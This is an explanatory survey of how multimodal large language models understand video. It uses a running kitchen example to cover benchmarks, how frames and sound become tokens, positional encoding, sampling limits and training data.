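# Video Understanding by Multimodal Large Language Models: Open-Ended Reasoning about Space and Time, and the Gap to Human Comprehension

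## What does understanding a video require beyond naming the action?

Video understanding is a field of artificial intelligence in which programs work out what happens in a recording. For most of the field's history, the output was a label, such as "shaking hands". Since about 2022, attention has moved to video language models, which are large language models that accept video frames, often with sound and text, and answer in words. Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and can therefore write. Users can ask a video language model any question. How much a right answer shows about the model's understanding depends on how much of the video the question requires, which can range from a glance to nearly all of it.

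### One minute in a kitchen

A one-minute video of a kitchen worktop might show a cook pouring oil into a pan on a lit burner and starting to chop an onion. After forty seconds the oil begins to smoke. The cook stops chopping, puts the knife down behind a fruit bowl, out of the camera's view, and turns the burner off.

"What is the cook doing?" is a recognition question, and it can be answered from almost any frame, which is one of the still images that make up a video. At a frame rate of 25 frames per second, the kitchen clip has 1,500 frames, and one showing a hand, a knife and half an onion is enough to answer the question.

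*Did the oil go into the pan before the cook cut the onion?* Answering a temporal question like this usually requires identifying at least two moments and their order. But a single frame showing oil in the pan and a whole onion on the board would be enough to answer this one. Writing temporal questions that a single frame can't answer is harder than it looks.

*Where is the knife at the end?* is a hard spatial question for this clip because the last frames do not show the knife. The viewer has to see it go behind the bowl and remember that it did. *Agentic Video Understanding* (Deng, Luo and Liu, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a memory may record that a person enters a kitchen, but tracking the state of the scene also means representing whether the person later leaves and what they carry. Researchers use the term spatio-temporal reasoning for working out where things are, how they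 move and in what order events happen.

Explaining why the cook stopped chopping takes more than knowing the order of events. The cook stopped because of the smoke, but the pouring of the oil and forty seconds of ordinary cooking also came before the stop. The viewer has to pick out the earlier event that made the cook stop, and it helps to know that smoking oil can catch fire.

*What would have happened if someone had moved the pan to a cold burner at the start?* No frame shows the answer to a counterfactual question. The viewer must know what a burner does to oil, take the heat away and run the minute forward again: no smoke, so no reason to stop, so the cook presumably goes on chopping. (Or runs out of onion.)

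The ranking is rough, since recognizing whether a half-second close-up shows salt or sugar may well be harder than explaining why someone jumped back from a hot pan.

A multiple-choice question lists possible answers, and the score is the share of questions the model answers correctly. A score means little unless it is compared with chance, the accuracy of random guessing, which is 20% with five options. An open-ended question has the model answer in its own words. This is closer to how people use these systems but much harder to grade, because a person or another model has to decide whether "the oil was burning" matches "smoke from the pan". The human baseline is the score people get on the same questions, and it depends on how researchers collect it, for instance on whether volunteers may replay the clip.

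### From labels to questions

Action classification needed none of this apparatus except a chance baseline. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of 400 human action classes with at least 400 clips each. Every clip lasts about ten seconds and comes from a different YouTube video. A model trained on the set gives each clip one of the 400 labels. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700 Human Action Dataset* (2019) describes an expanded version with 700 classes and around 650,000 clips. A longer list allows finer recognition, but it doesn't help a model work out that the knife is behind the bowl, because where the knife went is not an action class and the right output changes with the question.

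Video question answering goes beyond naming the action by giving the model a clip and a question about it. Two benchmarks from before large language models entered the field still shape how people think about the task.

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) uses deliberately simple visuals. Its 20,000 five-second clips show cubes, spheres and cylinders colliding on a tabletop. A physics simulator generated the clips, so the true cause of every event is recorded. The dataset leaves out questions about fixed properties that a single frame could answer. It includes descriptive questions (how many metal objects are moving when the video ends?), explanatory questions, predictive questions about what happens next, and counterfactual questions, which typically ask what would happen if an object were removed. The simulator ran for seven seconds, so predictions can be checked against the two seconds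 that the clips don't show.

They also defined "responsible for." One event is responsible for another if it is among that event's ancestors in the causal graph, a diagram that links each event to the events it directly caused. An object is responsible for an event if it took part in that event or any of its ancestors. By this rule, the lit burner in the kitchen is responsible for the cook's stopping, two causal steps later, but the onion is not.

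Chance takes some care here. Explanatory, predictive and counterfactual questions ask the model to mark every option as right or wrong, and a question counts only if all the marks are correct. A coin-tosser gets half the options right. On a predictive question, which has two options, the same coin-tosser gets both with probability ½ × ½, or 25%. With four options it is 1 in 16, a little over 6%; the measured figures come out somewhat higher because some questions have fewer options. The results for the best of the existing models that Yi and colleagues tried were these:

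| Question type | Random answers, % of questions right | Best existing model in 2019, % |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 29.2 | 86.4 |
| Explanatory | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Predictive | 25.5 | 48.9 |
| Counterfactual | 10.3 | 25.1 |

So the models could describe what was in the videos but mostly could not explain why something happened or what would have happened under different conditions. The results in the table are now out of date. *Think before You Simulate* (2025) reports the best results to that date on all four question types, using a system in which explicit logical rules direct a neural network. The questions are still in use, and *Asking the World* (2026) tests on a thousand of the videos.

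Tabletop collisions leave out people, who prompt most "why" questions. *NExT-QA* (Xiao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) uses 5,440 everyday videos, averaging 44 seconds, of subjects such as family time, children playing and pets. Over a year, 100 undergraduates wrote roughly 52,000 questions and answers about them. About half are causal, such as why a toddler is crying (he fell backwards), 29% are temporal and 23% descriptive. For a causal question, both the cause and the effect had to be visible. The smoke in the kitchen would qualify, but a phone buzzing in a pocket that makes a cook stop would not. This restriction limits how far the scores generalise, because much human behaviour has causes off camera.

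On the five-option version, people scored 88.4% on the validation set, the best model scored 49.7%, and random choice scored 20.1%. A model given only the questions and options, without the video, reached 43.8%, so the video added about six points.

Xiao and colleagues also asked the questions in open-ended form. When asked to choose what the adult does after a baby starts crawling away, four models all picked the correct option, "follow the baby". When they had to answer in their own words, they wrote "crawl away", "pick up baby", "push the baby" and "change walker". Xiao and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to tell right options from wrong ones without grasping what the people in the videos were doing. One example cannot prove this, but the overall open-ended scores also support it. The best model scored 21.5 and the model without video 18.9 on a scale from 0 to 100 that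 gives partial credit for related words.

### Joining a video encoder to a language model

By this time, some models could score how well an image and a sentence fit. To answer a question with such a model, you have to supply the candidate answers yourself and see which one scores highest, so the answer still comes from a fixed set of labels, though the set is easier to change. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) describes this limitation and avoids it by connecting a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into lists of numbers, to a language model of up to 70 billion parameters. Both were frozen, meaning that further training left them unchanged, and new layers were trained between them to carry information from the encoder to the language model. Flamingo sampled video at one frame per second and compressed the result, whatever its length, into 64 visual tokens, which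 are lists of numbers that the language model takes in alongside its words. The minute in the kitchen would shrink from 1,500 frames to 60, and then to 64 tokens, or about one per second. The next section explains how frames become tokens.

Even so, Flamingo scored 33.5 on the open-ended questions in NExT-QA after seeing 32 worked examples, while the best earlier system, trained on some 38,000 questions from the benchmark, scored 25.2. A language model trained on a lot of text has already learned much about why adults run after crawling babies, and the scores don't separate the gain due to that knowledge from the gain due to better use of the video.

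Flamingo could converse about several images, and models built for conversation about video followed in 2023. *Video-ChatGPT* (Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues, 2023) connected CLIP, a widely used vision encoder, to Vicuna, a language model that anyone could download. It kept both frozen and trained only a single layer between them, using 100,000 video-instruction pairs, many produced semi-automatically. A user could ask for a summary, then ask questions about colours, sequence or mood. VideoChat, a similar system, appeared at about the same time, and dozens followed.

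### How researchers have divided up the field

Tang, Bi and colleagues published an early survey of these models, *Video Understanding with Large Language Models* (2023), and later extended it to cover work from the first half of 2024. They called the models' abilities "surprisingly advanced" and highlighted open-ended reasoning at several levels of detail combined with commonsense knowledge. These levels were abstract tasks, such as naming or summarising the whole clip; temporal tasks, such as finding when smoke starts; and spatiotemporal tasks, such as following a knife from hand to bowl. They sorted systems by how the video reaches the language model. In some, separate tools first turn the video into text (captions, transcripts, lists of tracked objects) for the language model to read. In others, an encoder supplies visual tokens, as in Flamingo, and a few systems do both.

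The claim holds better for these systems as a class than for any one of them. Tang and colleagues note that models that simply decode visual tokens into text mostly did general question answering and captioning, without precise location in space or time. Finding moments or drawing boxes around objects generally took a different design, with special outputs for timestamps and coordinates. In their comparison table, a GPT model graded the answers of 26 systems on several qualities, and all 26 scored lower on temporal understanding than on understanding of context. Video-ChatGPT scored 2.16 against 2.69, and GPT-4V, the strongest in the table, scored 3.94 against 4.37. Tang and colleagues warn that such scores shift when the grading model is updated, so the size of the gap is less reliable than its direction.

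Commonsense knowledge lets a model explain the cook's alarm at the smoke, but it would also let a model that never received a frame showing smoke guess plausibly that something was burning.

Tang and colleagues listed several limits of video models. The models struggled with fine detail, because analyzing a video frame by frame takes a lot of computation and suitable data are scarce. Emotions and the dynamics of a scene were harder still. In long videos, the models had trouble finding the important events. Sight, sound and text were hard to align in time, and little research had attempted it. Models also described things that were not in the video, a failure called hallucination. Finally, such systems were costly to run at scale.

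Much of the 2023 scheme concerns where the language model sits in the system and what input it receives. *Watch, Remember, Reason* (Meng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the field by what a system has to do. Watching means extracting evidence relevant to the question from frames, sound and text. Remembering means updating a store of evidence moment by moment, based on its previous state, the new evidence and the question. Reasoning means using the extracted evidence and the memory to reach an answer, and may include identifying the time and place in the video that support it.

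This division is useful in the knife example because a wrong answer could come from any of the three parts. Perhaps no sampled frame showed the hand going behind the bowl. Many of the 2023 systems trained on eight or fewer frames per video, and eight frames from a one-minute clip is one every seven and a half seconds. The model may instead have had the frame but lost the detail in compression, or kept the detail but drawn the wrong conclusion. In most systems, however, a single network does much of this work, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody can tell from a wrong answer alone which part failed. Most of the controlled tests in the following sections are designed to identify the part that failed.

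Deng and colleagues make a different distinction, between models that receive one fixed set of frames and agents that choose what to look at. An agent must keep track of the evidence it has gathered and make at least one choice that affects what happens next, such as which stretch of video to inspect or when to stop and answer. If sixty sampled frames all miss the moment with the knife, a fixed-input model can only guess, while an agent can request more frames from around the forty-second mark.

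## How does a language model take in video, images, sound and text?

A language model processes its input as a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word, and the model first converts each one into a list of a few thousand numbers. Frames and sound must be converted into the same form. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes one way to do this in detail. Qwen3-VL is a family of models with 2 to 235 billion parameters, built by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. The models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Alibaba has released successors, but the basic steps have changed little.

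### From frames to visual tokens

Suppose a user uploads the one-minute kitchen video and asks where the knife is. The software first samples frames. The Qwen team used two frames per second in most of its own tests, which would keep 120 of the video's 1,500 frames and discard the rest before any network processes them.

Next, the software cuts each frame into square patches, 16 pixels on each side in the released models. It also groups the frames in pairs, so each patch covers the same bit of worktop at two moments half a second apart. A frame of 1,024 by 576 pixels gives 64 × 36 = 2,304 patches.

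The patches go to the vision encoder, a version of SigLIP-2 that the Qwen team trained further. Google originally trained SigLIP-2 to match images with text. The encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers and mixes in information from the other patches, so the list for a patch of blade also reflects the hand holding it. It handles each pair of frames separately, so the language model has to make any comparison between the tenth second and the forty-fifth later.

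A small two-layer network, the merger, then combines each block of 2 × 2 neighbouring patches into a single visual token of the length the language model expects. The 2,304 patches from each pair of frames become 576 tokens, so the clip's 60 pairs become 34,560. Flamingo, by comparison, compressed any clip into 64. Each token stands for a square of 32 × 32 pixels over two frames, so if the tip of the knife is ten pixels wide, it shares a token with its surroundings.

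Qwen3-VL also uses DeepStack, which adds features from three intermediate layers of the encoder to the visual tokens in the first three layers of the language model. These features hold finer visual detail than the last layer's, and adding them doesn't increase the number of tokens. The gain for video seems small. When *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) switched DeepStack off, the model's score on 1,580 questions from TempCompass, which tests understanding of things like speed, direction and order, changed by about one point.

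### One sequence for pictures, sound and words

The software then puts the visual tokens and the question into one sequence. *AVTime* (2026) gives the template used with two Qwen models that accept sound. The template starts with a system message with general instructions, followed by the user's message and then the place where the answer begins. The user's message contains a placeholder for the video and its sound, followed by the request. The software replaces the placeholder with the visual and audio tokens.

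The order of the video and the question matters because each token in these models can draw only on the tokens before it. With the video first, the model processes the frames without any information about the question, so the encoder and the merger compress the kitchen video the same way whether the user asks about the knife or the weather outside the window. The words of the question can then draw on all the frames. Google's *Video understanding*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, recommends this order.

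Subtitles are already text and need no encoder, so the software can insert each line next to the frames it belongs to. A transcript leaves out the sizzle of the oil, the tone of a voice and any music, but models that accept sound directly can use these.

A recent example is WeMM-Video (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a family of open-weight models that the Chinese company Tencent and Tsinghua University released in November 2026. It builds on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 for pictures and language, keeps their vision encoders, and adds a sound encoder based on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition network. The sound encoder takes in 16,000 measurements of the sound wave per second, in 30-second chunks. A small second network then compresses each tenth of a second, or 1,600 measurements, into one audio token. The software arranges the visual and audio tokens in chronological order, with written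 timestamps between them, so that the hiss at second forty sits beside the first frames with smoke.

Other systems use more or fewer tokens for each second of sound. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives 6.25 audio tokens per second, or one every 160 milliseconds. Google's developer documentation page *Media resolution* gives 25 per second for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4.

### Coding position in time, height and width

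Once everything is in one sequence, the model needs information about each token's position. Language models relate tokens to each other through attention. Each token i produces a query qᵢ and each token j a key kⱼ, both lists of d numbers, and their dot product determines how much token i draws on token j. By itself, this product does not depend on the tokens' positions.

Most current models add position by rotation. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models*, set out the mathematics. Split the d numbers into d/2 pairs and treat each pair (x, y) as a point on a plane. For a token at position m, rotate pair number ℓ by the angle φ = θ_ℓ × m, where θ_ℓ is a fixed speed that differs from pair to pair:

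(x, y) → (x cos φ − y sin φ, x sin φ + y cos φ)

Write R(m) for all these rotations together. The score between two tokens is then

sᵢⱼ = (R(mᵢ) qᵢ)ᵀ (R(mⱼ) kⱼ) = qᵢᵀ R(mⱼ − mᵢ) kⱼ

Only the difference between the two positions remains. This suits text, where it matters that one word comes three places after another, not that it is the 5,000th word.

*HoPE* (2025) argues that numbering positions in a single sequence suits video poorly. In the kitchen clip, each pair of frames gives a grid of tokens with 32 columns and 18 rows. If the software numbers the tokens row by row and frame by frame, tokens that are close together in the scene can be far apart in the numbering, and tokens that are far apart in the scene can be close together in the numbering.

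| Two visual tokens | Distance in one line | Offset in (time, height, width) |
|---|---|---|
| One directly below the other | 32 | (0, 1, 0) |
| Same place, next pair of frames | 576 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Bottom right corner, then top left corner of the next pair | 1 | (1, −17, −31) |

The last column shows the remedy, which Alibaba introduced with Qwen2-VL in 2024 under the name multimodal rotary position embedding, or MRoPE. Each token gets three coordinates, p = (t, h, w). The method assigns each pair of numbers ℓ to one axis a(ℓ), which is time, height or width, and rotates it according to the coordinate on that axis alone:

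φ_ℓ = θ_ℓ × p_a(ℓ), and sᵢⱼ = qᵢᵀ R(pⱼ − pᵢ) kⱼ

All tokens in a frame share the same t. Text tokens have no height or width, so they get three equal coordinates, t = h = w. The formula then reduces to the one for plain text, so a language model trained only on text can work as before.

The last choice is which pairs of numbers go to which axis. The speeds θ_ℓ fall steadily from fast to slow. Fast pairs distinguish nearby positions well but soon complete a full turn and repeat, while slow pairs can track long distances. According to *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (2025), the original layout gave the fast pairs to time, the middle ones to height and the slow ones to width. If the speeds run from 1 down to 1/10,000, a common setting, and time gets the fastest third, then even the slowest pair that tracks time completes a turn about every 135 positions,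 so the model gets no slowly changing signal of how far apart two distant moments are. Qwen3-VL instead assigns pairs to the axes in rotation (time, height, width, time, height, width and so on), so that each axis gets both fast and slow pairs. The Qwen team reports that the original layout had hurt results on long videos.

Giving text coordinates in this system has a side effect that Liu and colleagues investigated. The word "knife" has no location in the picture, yet its coordinates put it at some offset from every patch, and that offset differs between patches. Attention from the word to the picture therefore depends partly on where a patch lies, even if its content stays the same. Some designers considered this a useful reference point, while others considered it a nuisance.

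Liu and colleagues showed that no single set of coordinates can remove the effect without also destroying the layout of the picture. Take a word x and two patches a and b. Rotating from a to b is the same as undoing the rotation from x to a and then applying the one from x to b. If x has the same relative position to both patches, the two rotations cancel, leaving a and b with no relative position. So they used one set of coordinates when words attend to patches and another when patches attend to patches, and tested models with each switched on and off. Encoding the relative positions of patches helped models point to the right place in an image, but encoding positions between words and patches helped little and sometimes hurt.

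### Writing the time down

The coordinate t can also track clock time, increasing by a fixed amount per second of video, as in Qwen2.5-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3-VL. The Qwen team found that this makes the values of t very large and widely spaced in long videos, and that the model learns the scheme well only from training videos at many different frame rates, which are expensive to prepare.

According to the Qwen3.5-Omni report, the model advances t by one every 160 milliseconds, so frames one second apart are about six steps apart and an hour spans 22,500 steps. The developers found that such sparse numbering weakened the model's understanding of long videos with sound.

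Qwen3-VL writes the time as text, for instance "3.0 seconds" in angle brackets, before each group of frames, so the time coordinate only has to keep the frames in order. During training, the Qwen team wrote some timestamps in seconds and others in hours, minutes and seconds so that the model would learn both formats. The timestamps take up a little of the input, but they make questions about time easier. If a user asks when the oil began to smoke, the model can almost copy the answer from the text next to the first smoky frames. WeMM-Video also writes timestamps, Gemini gets one every second, and Qwen3.5-Omni adds them to the sound at random intervals.

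### Attached encoders and joint training

In the first stage of training Qwen3-VL, the Qwen team trains only the merger and keeps the rest frozen, as in Flamingo and Video-ChatGPT. The team then unfreezes everything and trains the parts together. The short first stage lets the merger learn a usable translation before its errors can disturb a language model that already works.

Some newer models learn from text and pictures together from early on. Qwen says its Qwen3.5 models were built through "early fusion training on multimodal tokens", and Alibaba says they were trained on trillions of vision-language tokens, including images and video. One of these models is the base of the 9-billion-parameter WeMM-Video. Google describes Gemini as natively multimodal, a term for the same general approach.

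The argument for joint training is that an attached encoder was trained for a different purpose. Training a network to match pictures with captions does little to preserve details that captions rarely mention, such as which side of the bowl the knife is on, and a frozen language model can't recover what the encoder leaves out. The argument for attaching an encoder is mainly cost, since a developer can reuse two expensive networks and keep the language model's skill with text. The two approaches overlap. A jointly trained model such as Qwen3.5 still has a vision encoder and a connecting layer, but its parts were trained together for longer.

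WeMM-Video combines the two approaches. Its base model learned pictures and words together, but the sound module came later. In the first training stage, Tang, Yang and colleagues trained only the layer that connects sound to the language model, and they kept the vision encoder frozen throughout. Adding sound did little harm to the model's handling of silent video. The largest WeMM-Video scored 45.2% on the soundless version of Video-MME-v2, a general video benchmark, against 45.3% for the Qwen3.6 model it was built on, and 80.4% against 82.5% on the older Video-MME. Such comparisons don't settle which approach is better, because the models also differ in size, data and later training.

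### Why a model trained mostly on images can handle video

In its first full training stage, Qwen3-VL trained on about a trillion tokens of text, captioned images, documents and what the Qwen team calls a small amount of video. The next stage used much more video. Older systems could answer questions about video without having trained on any. *DeepStack* (2024), which introduced the technique of that name, tested one such model by taking six evenly spaced frames from each clip, arranging them in a grid of two rows and three columns, and giving the model the grid as a single picture.

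This works because still frames already contain most of the information needed to answer a question. A model that recognises a pan, a flame and smoke in photographs also recognises them in video frames. The rest comes from its language training, which taught it that events described one after another usually happened in that order, and that 40 seconds comes after 10. A video with timestamps resembles an illustrated diary. Training on web pages that mix text with several images also gives the model practice in relating one picture to another.

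Training on images does not teach a model to recognize changes that are visible only across frames. A photograph of a hand near a switch, for example, doesn't show whether the hand is turning it on or off. When a model receives only six frames from a minute of video, they are ten seconds or more apart, so most such movements are missing from the input. A later section covers how well models perceive motion when the frames do show it.

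### What a minute and an hour cost

The number of tokens a video takes up follows from a simple product:

tokens = seconds × frames per second × tokens per frame

According to Google, Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 use 70 tokens per frame by default and 280 at high resolution. The default frame rate is one frame per second, and sound adds 25 tokens per second at either resolution.

| Setting | One minute | One hour |
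|---|---|---|
| Gemini, default, frames only | 60 × 1 × 70 = 4,200 | 252,000 |
| Gemini, default, with sound | 5,700 | 342,000 |
| Gemini, high resolution, frames only | 60 × 1 × 280 = 16,800 | 1,008,000 |
| Gemini, high resolution, with sound | 18,300 | 1,098,000 |
| Qwen3-VL, frames of 1,024 × 576 pixels | 60 × 2 × 288 = 34,560 | 2,073,600 without a cap |

Qwen3-VL's 288 tokens per frame are half of the 576 above, because two frames share each token.

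Actual token counts are a little higher than the published rates predict. In *Gemini 3 Flash*, the GDELT Project, which analyses news media around the world, found that a 30-minute news broadcast took 191,478 tokens at low resolution, which Google treats as identical to the default for video, and 559,560 at high. The published rates predict 171,000 and 549,000. The timestamps probably account for some of the difference.

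A model can take in only so many tokens at once, a limit called the context window. Google states that a window of one million tokens holds about three hours of video at low resolution or one hour at high, which roughly matches the table. Qwen3-VL's window is about 256,000 tokens, and the Qwen team limited its tests to 2,048 frames and 224,000 video tokens per video. At the frame size in the example, a video longer than about six and a half minutes exceeds the token limit, so the software shrinks the frames. Beyond 17 minutes, the video exceeds the frame limit too, so the software also samples frames less often. An hour of video gets one frame every 1.8 seconds and about 219 tokens per pair of frames instead of 576.

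*Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5* (Baddepudi, Yang and Lučić, 2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, scored 84.7% on Video-MME at low resolution and 85.2% at the higher one. The small difference suggests that few questions in that benchmark depend on small details, so the scores are little help in predicting whether the model could read the label on the oil bottle at low resolution. Google recommends high resolution for video with dense text.

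### What sampling loses

Frames are moments, and anything that happens entirely between two of them is missing from the picture. Suppose an event lasts d seconds and the software samples f frames per second, so that the frames are 1/f seconds apart. The event appears in at least one frame if it starts less than d seconds before the next frame. If it is equally likely to start at any point in the gap, the probability of this is d divided by 1/f, up to a maximum of one:

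P(at least one frame) = min(1, d × f)

If the hands touch for 0.2 seconds in a clap, the chance that a sampled frame shows the contact is 0.2 times the number of frames per second. That is one in five at one frame per second, two in five at two frames per second, about one in nine for Qwen3-VL on an hour of video, and one in 37 for a model that takes eight frames from a minute. Capturing every such clap requires five frames per second, which at Gemini's default resolution comes to 1.26 million tokens for an hour of video without sound.

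Recognising a movement generally takes at least two frames. A still of two hands touching could show a clap, a prayer or someone rubbing in hand cream. If a movement lasts d seconds and the model receives f frames per second, the probability of getting at least two frames of it is zero when d × f is below 1, d × f − 1 when d × f is between 1 and 2, and 1 above that. If the cook takes 1.5 seconds to slide the knife behind the bowl, a model that receives one frame per second has a 50% chance of getting two frames of the movement.

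Sampling can also misrepresent regular movements. If someone claps once per second and the software takes frames at exactly the same rate, every frame falls at the same point in the cycle. Four times out of five, all sixty frames from a minute of clapping show the hands apart.

Google warns that fast action may lose detail at its default sampling rate, which developers can change. Some Gemini models can also choose which parts of a video to load and how densely to sample them, as a later section explains. More frames usually help. *OmniVideoBench* (Li, Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models with 32, 64, 128 and 256 frames per video, and accuracy rose with each step, especially on long videos.

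An audio encoder processes the whole signal, so a clap that falls between two sampled video frames is still part of its input. How much that helps depends on whether the model can use sound and picture together.

### How well models combine sound and picture

One way to check is to ask the same questions with and without the soundtrack. Tang, Yang and colleagues list both kinds of score on Video-MME-v2 for their own model and three proprietary ones:

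| Model | Silent, % | With sound, % | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 55.6 | 63.2 | 7.6 |
| Seed2.0 Mini (ByteDance) | 44.4 | 51.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash (Alibaba) | 33.7 | 36.6 | 2.9 |
| WeMM-Video, 35 billion parameters | 45.2 | 54.9 | 9.7 |

All four improve, but this could happen even if a model doesn't combine sound and picture. If a narrator states the answer, a model that transcribes speech well can answer without using the picture.

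Li and colleagues designed OmniVideoBench to rule this out. They wrote about 2,500 multiple-choice questions on videos from YouTube and the Chinese site Bilibili, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash try them with only the picture or only the sound. They discarded questions that it answered correctly with a plausible explanation. Further checks left 1,000 questions on 628 videos, which last from a few seconds to about half an hour. One question asks where a poster hangs relative to a person identified only by the dialogue, so the viewer needs the sound to identify the speaker and the picture to locate the poster.

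Li and colleagues also sorted the questions by the kind of sound involved:

| System | Music (91 questions), % | Other sounds (147), % | Speech (762), % | All, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.81 | 55.17 | 64.13 | 61.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.46 | 57.72 | 61.66 | 58.90 |
| Qwen3-Omni, 30 billion parameters | 37.36 | 34.67 | 39.26 | 38.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, a language model without video or sound | 28.57 | 26.17 | 27.28 | 27.60 |

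Li and colleagues recruited ten people, who scored 82.69% overall with no time limit. Two were music experts, who answered the questions that needed musical knowledge.

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 35 of 91 music questions correctly (38.46%). With so few questions, its true accuracy could easily be ten points higher or lower, but the gap to its 61.66% on speech is too large to be due to chance. Li and colleagues suggest that models do worse on music because it conveys mood, which they have trouble turning into evidence, whereas speech carries explicit content and most other sounds belong to a visible event. Gemini 3 Pro answered about a dozen more music questions correctly, though part of that improvement may be chance.

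When Li and colleagues removed the sound, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell from 41.5% to 31.3%, not far above chance. That drop probably overstates how much the sound contributes, because they had already used the same model to filter out questions it could answer from the picture alone. A more informative test added an automatic transcript of the speech to silent video, which improved every model tested. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 2025 model that received the sound, did worse than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model of the same size that received the transcript instead. Transcripts helped little on questions about music and other sounds. When Li and colleagues removed the answer options, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell from 41.5% to 27.06%.

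Newer scores on the benchmark are higher but hard to compare. Tang, Yang and colleagues report 55.3% for WeMM-Video and 63.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. Li and colleagues had measured 55.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, and their score for Qwen3-Omni was also lower, by seven points. Differences in settings, such as the number of frames or the amount of reasoning before the answer, could explain these gaps. Differences of a few points between models in different reports therefore mean little.

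Misaligning sounds and pictures is a more direct test of whether a model links them correctly. *Omni2Web* (2026) tests whether models can recover instructions from recordings in which speech refers to what is happening on a web page. In 300 of the recordings, the researchers shifted only the sound, by five seconds, so the words no longer matched the screen. Scores fell by 11.65 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and by 13.73 points, from 48.39 to 34.66, for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. Since only the timing had changed, the models must have been using it.

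A five-second shift is coarse, however. *AVTrace* (2026) measures how precisely open models locate events in time. Qwen3-Omni, the best of the five unmodified models it tested, came within one second of the right moment in 42.6% of cases and within half a second in 25.3%, with an average error of 3.2 seconds. Qwen3-Omni listed a whole chain of events correctly in 0.3% of cases.

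## How are these models trained to answer open questions and to reason?

Developers usually train a video language model in three phases. The model learns to describe pictures and clips during pretraining, then to answer questions about them during instruction tuning. During reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and a program scores them. The first two phases need correct descriptions and answers from people or another model, while the third needs only a way to check the model's answers.

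### Pretraining on captions

In the first two phases the model learns as a text-only language model does, by predicting the next token. For a video v and a caption with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the training program computes

loss = −[log p(y₁ | v) + log p(y₂ | v, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | v, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Suppose a caption for the kitchen clip ends with "turns off the burner". If the model gives "burner" a probability of 0.5, the word adds 0.69 to the loss, and at 0.9 it adds 0.11. But the model could reach 0.9 from the preceding words alone, since there are few things a cook turns off. "Puts the knife behind the fruit bowl" is different, because nothing in the text favours the bowl over the sink. Detailed captions therefore teach more about the video than short ones, and developers go to some trouble to get them.

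Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *VideoChat3*, document how they trained a model with 4 billion parameters, and they published the weights, the code and the data:

| Stage | Training examples | Parts that change |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the vision encoder | 7.59 million | Connecting layer, then everything |
| Captioning | 3.47 million | Connecting layer, then everything |
| Answering questions | 10.33 million | Everything |
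| Long and live video | 3.41 million | Connecting layer and language model |

They prepare the encoder by attaching it to a temporary language model, training the two together on captions, and then discarding the language model. Still images dominate the data even late in training. The captioning stage uses 2.56 million image captions. The question stage uses 5.65 million examples about images, 1.81 million that contain only text, and fewer than three million about video. Li, Zhu and colleagues explain that many errors on video begin with misreading a single frame, for example by missing a small object.

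Their last two stages process about 60 billion tokens. Tencent's WeMM-Video trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens, and Tang, Yang and colleagues report that 45.4% of them came from material combining picture and sound.

### Where the questions and answers come from

Hand-written questions are expensive, so developers often have a stronger model write them. An early example is *LLaVA-Video* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The team chose 178,510 videos of up to three minutes, favouring those with several scene changes, and gave OpenAI's GPT-4o one frame per second. GPT-4o described each ten-second stretch, summarised the plot so far every 30 seconds and described the whole video at the end. From these descriptions, it wrote up to one question and answer for each of 16 types, such as time order, counting and camera direction. This produced 1.3 million training examples, of which 960,000 were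 open-ended questions. An earlier dataset used about one frame every seven seconds, and Zhang and colleagues blame such sparse sampling for hallucinated details.

With this method, the new model can learn only what the descriptions contain. If GPT-4o leaves out the knife going behind the bowl, it can't write a sound question about that movement, and if it gets the order of events wrong, the new model learns the mistake.

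In *Molmo2*, Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) objected that open models trained this way are in effect copies of proprietary ones. The group, based at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, built nine datasets without showing any video to a proprietary model. Annotators described 104,000 videos aloud, because people give more detail when they speak than when they type. Software transcribed the speech, a language model tidied the text, and the group's earlier image model added details from single frames. The captions average 924 words, compared with 547 in the LLaVA-Video data.

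Annotators also wrote 140,000 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model, drafted the answers without access to the videos, using captions from an early version of Molmo2, and the annotators corrected the drafts. A language model generated another 1.3 million questions from captions by the group's own captioning model, also using transcripts for 300,000 of them. For another dataset, people answered more than 650,000 requests by clicking on the right object at the right moment.

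To measure what the new data added, Clark and colleagues trained several 4-billion-parameter models on video data only. Adding their captions and questions to existing public datasets raised average accuracy on question benchmarks from 62.9% to 64.8%. The quality of the models' captions rose from 5.0 to 39.5, measured by F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's statements that are right) and recall (the share of the reference statements that it makes):

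F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The new data greatly improved long descriptions but barely affected short answers. Pointing helped with counting on the group's own test, where a model that pointed to each item before giving the total was right 34.5% of the time, compared with 28.1% for one that gave the total directly. On a second test, the two did equally well.

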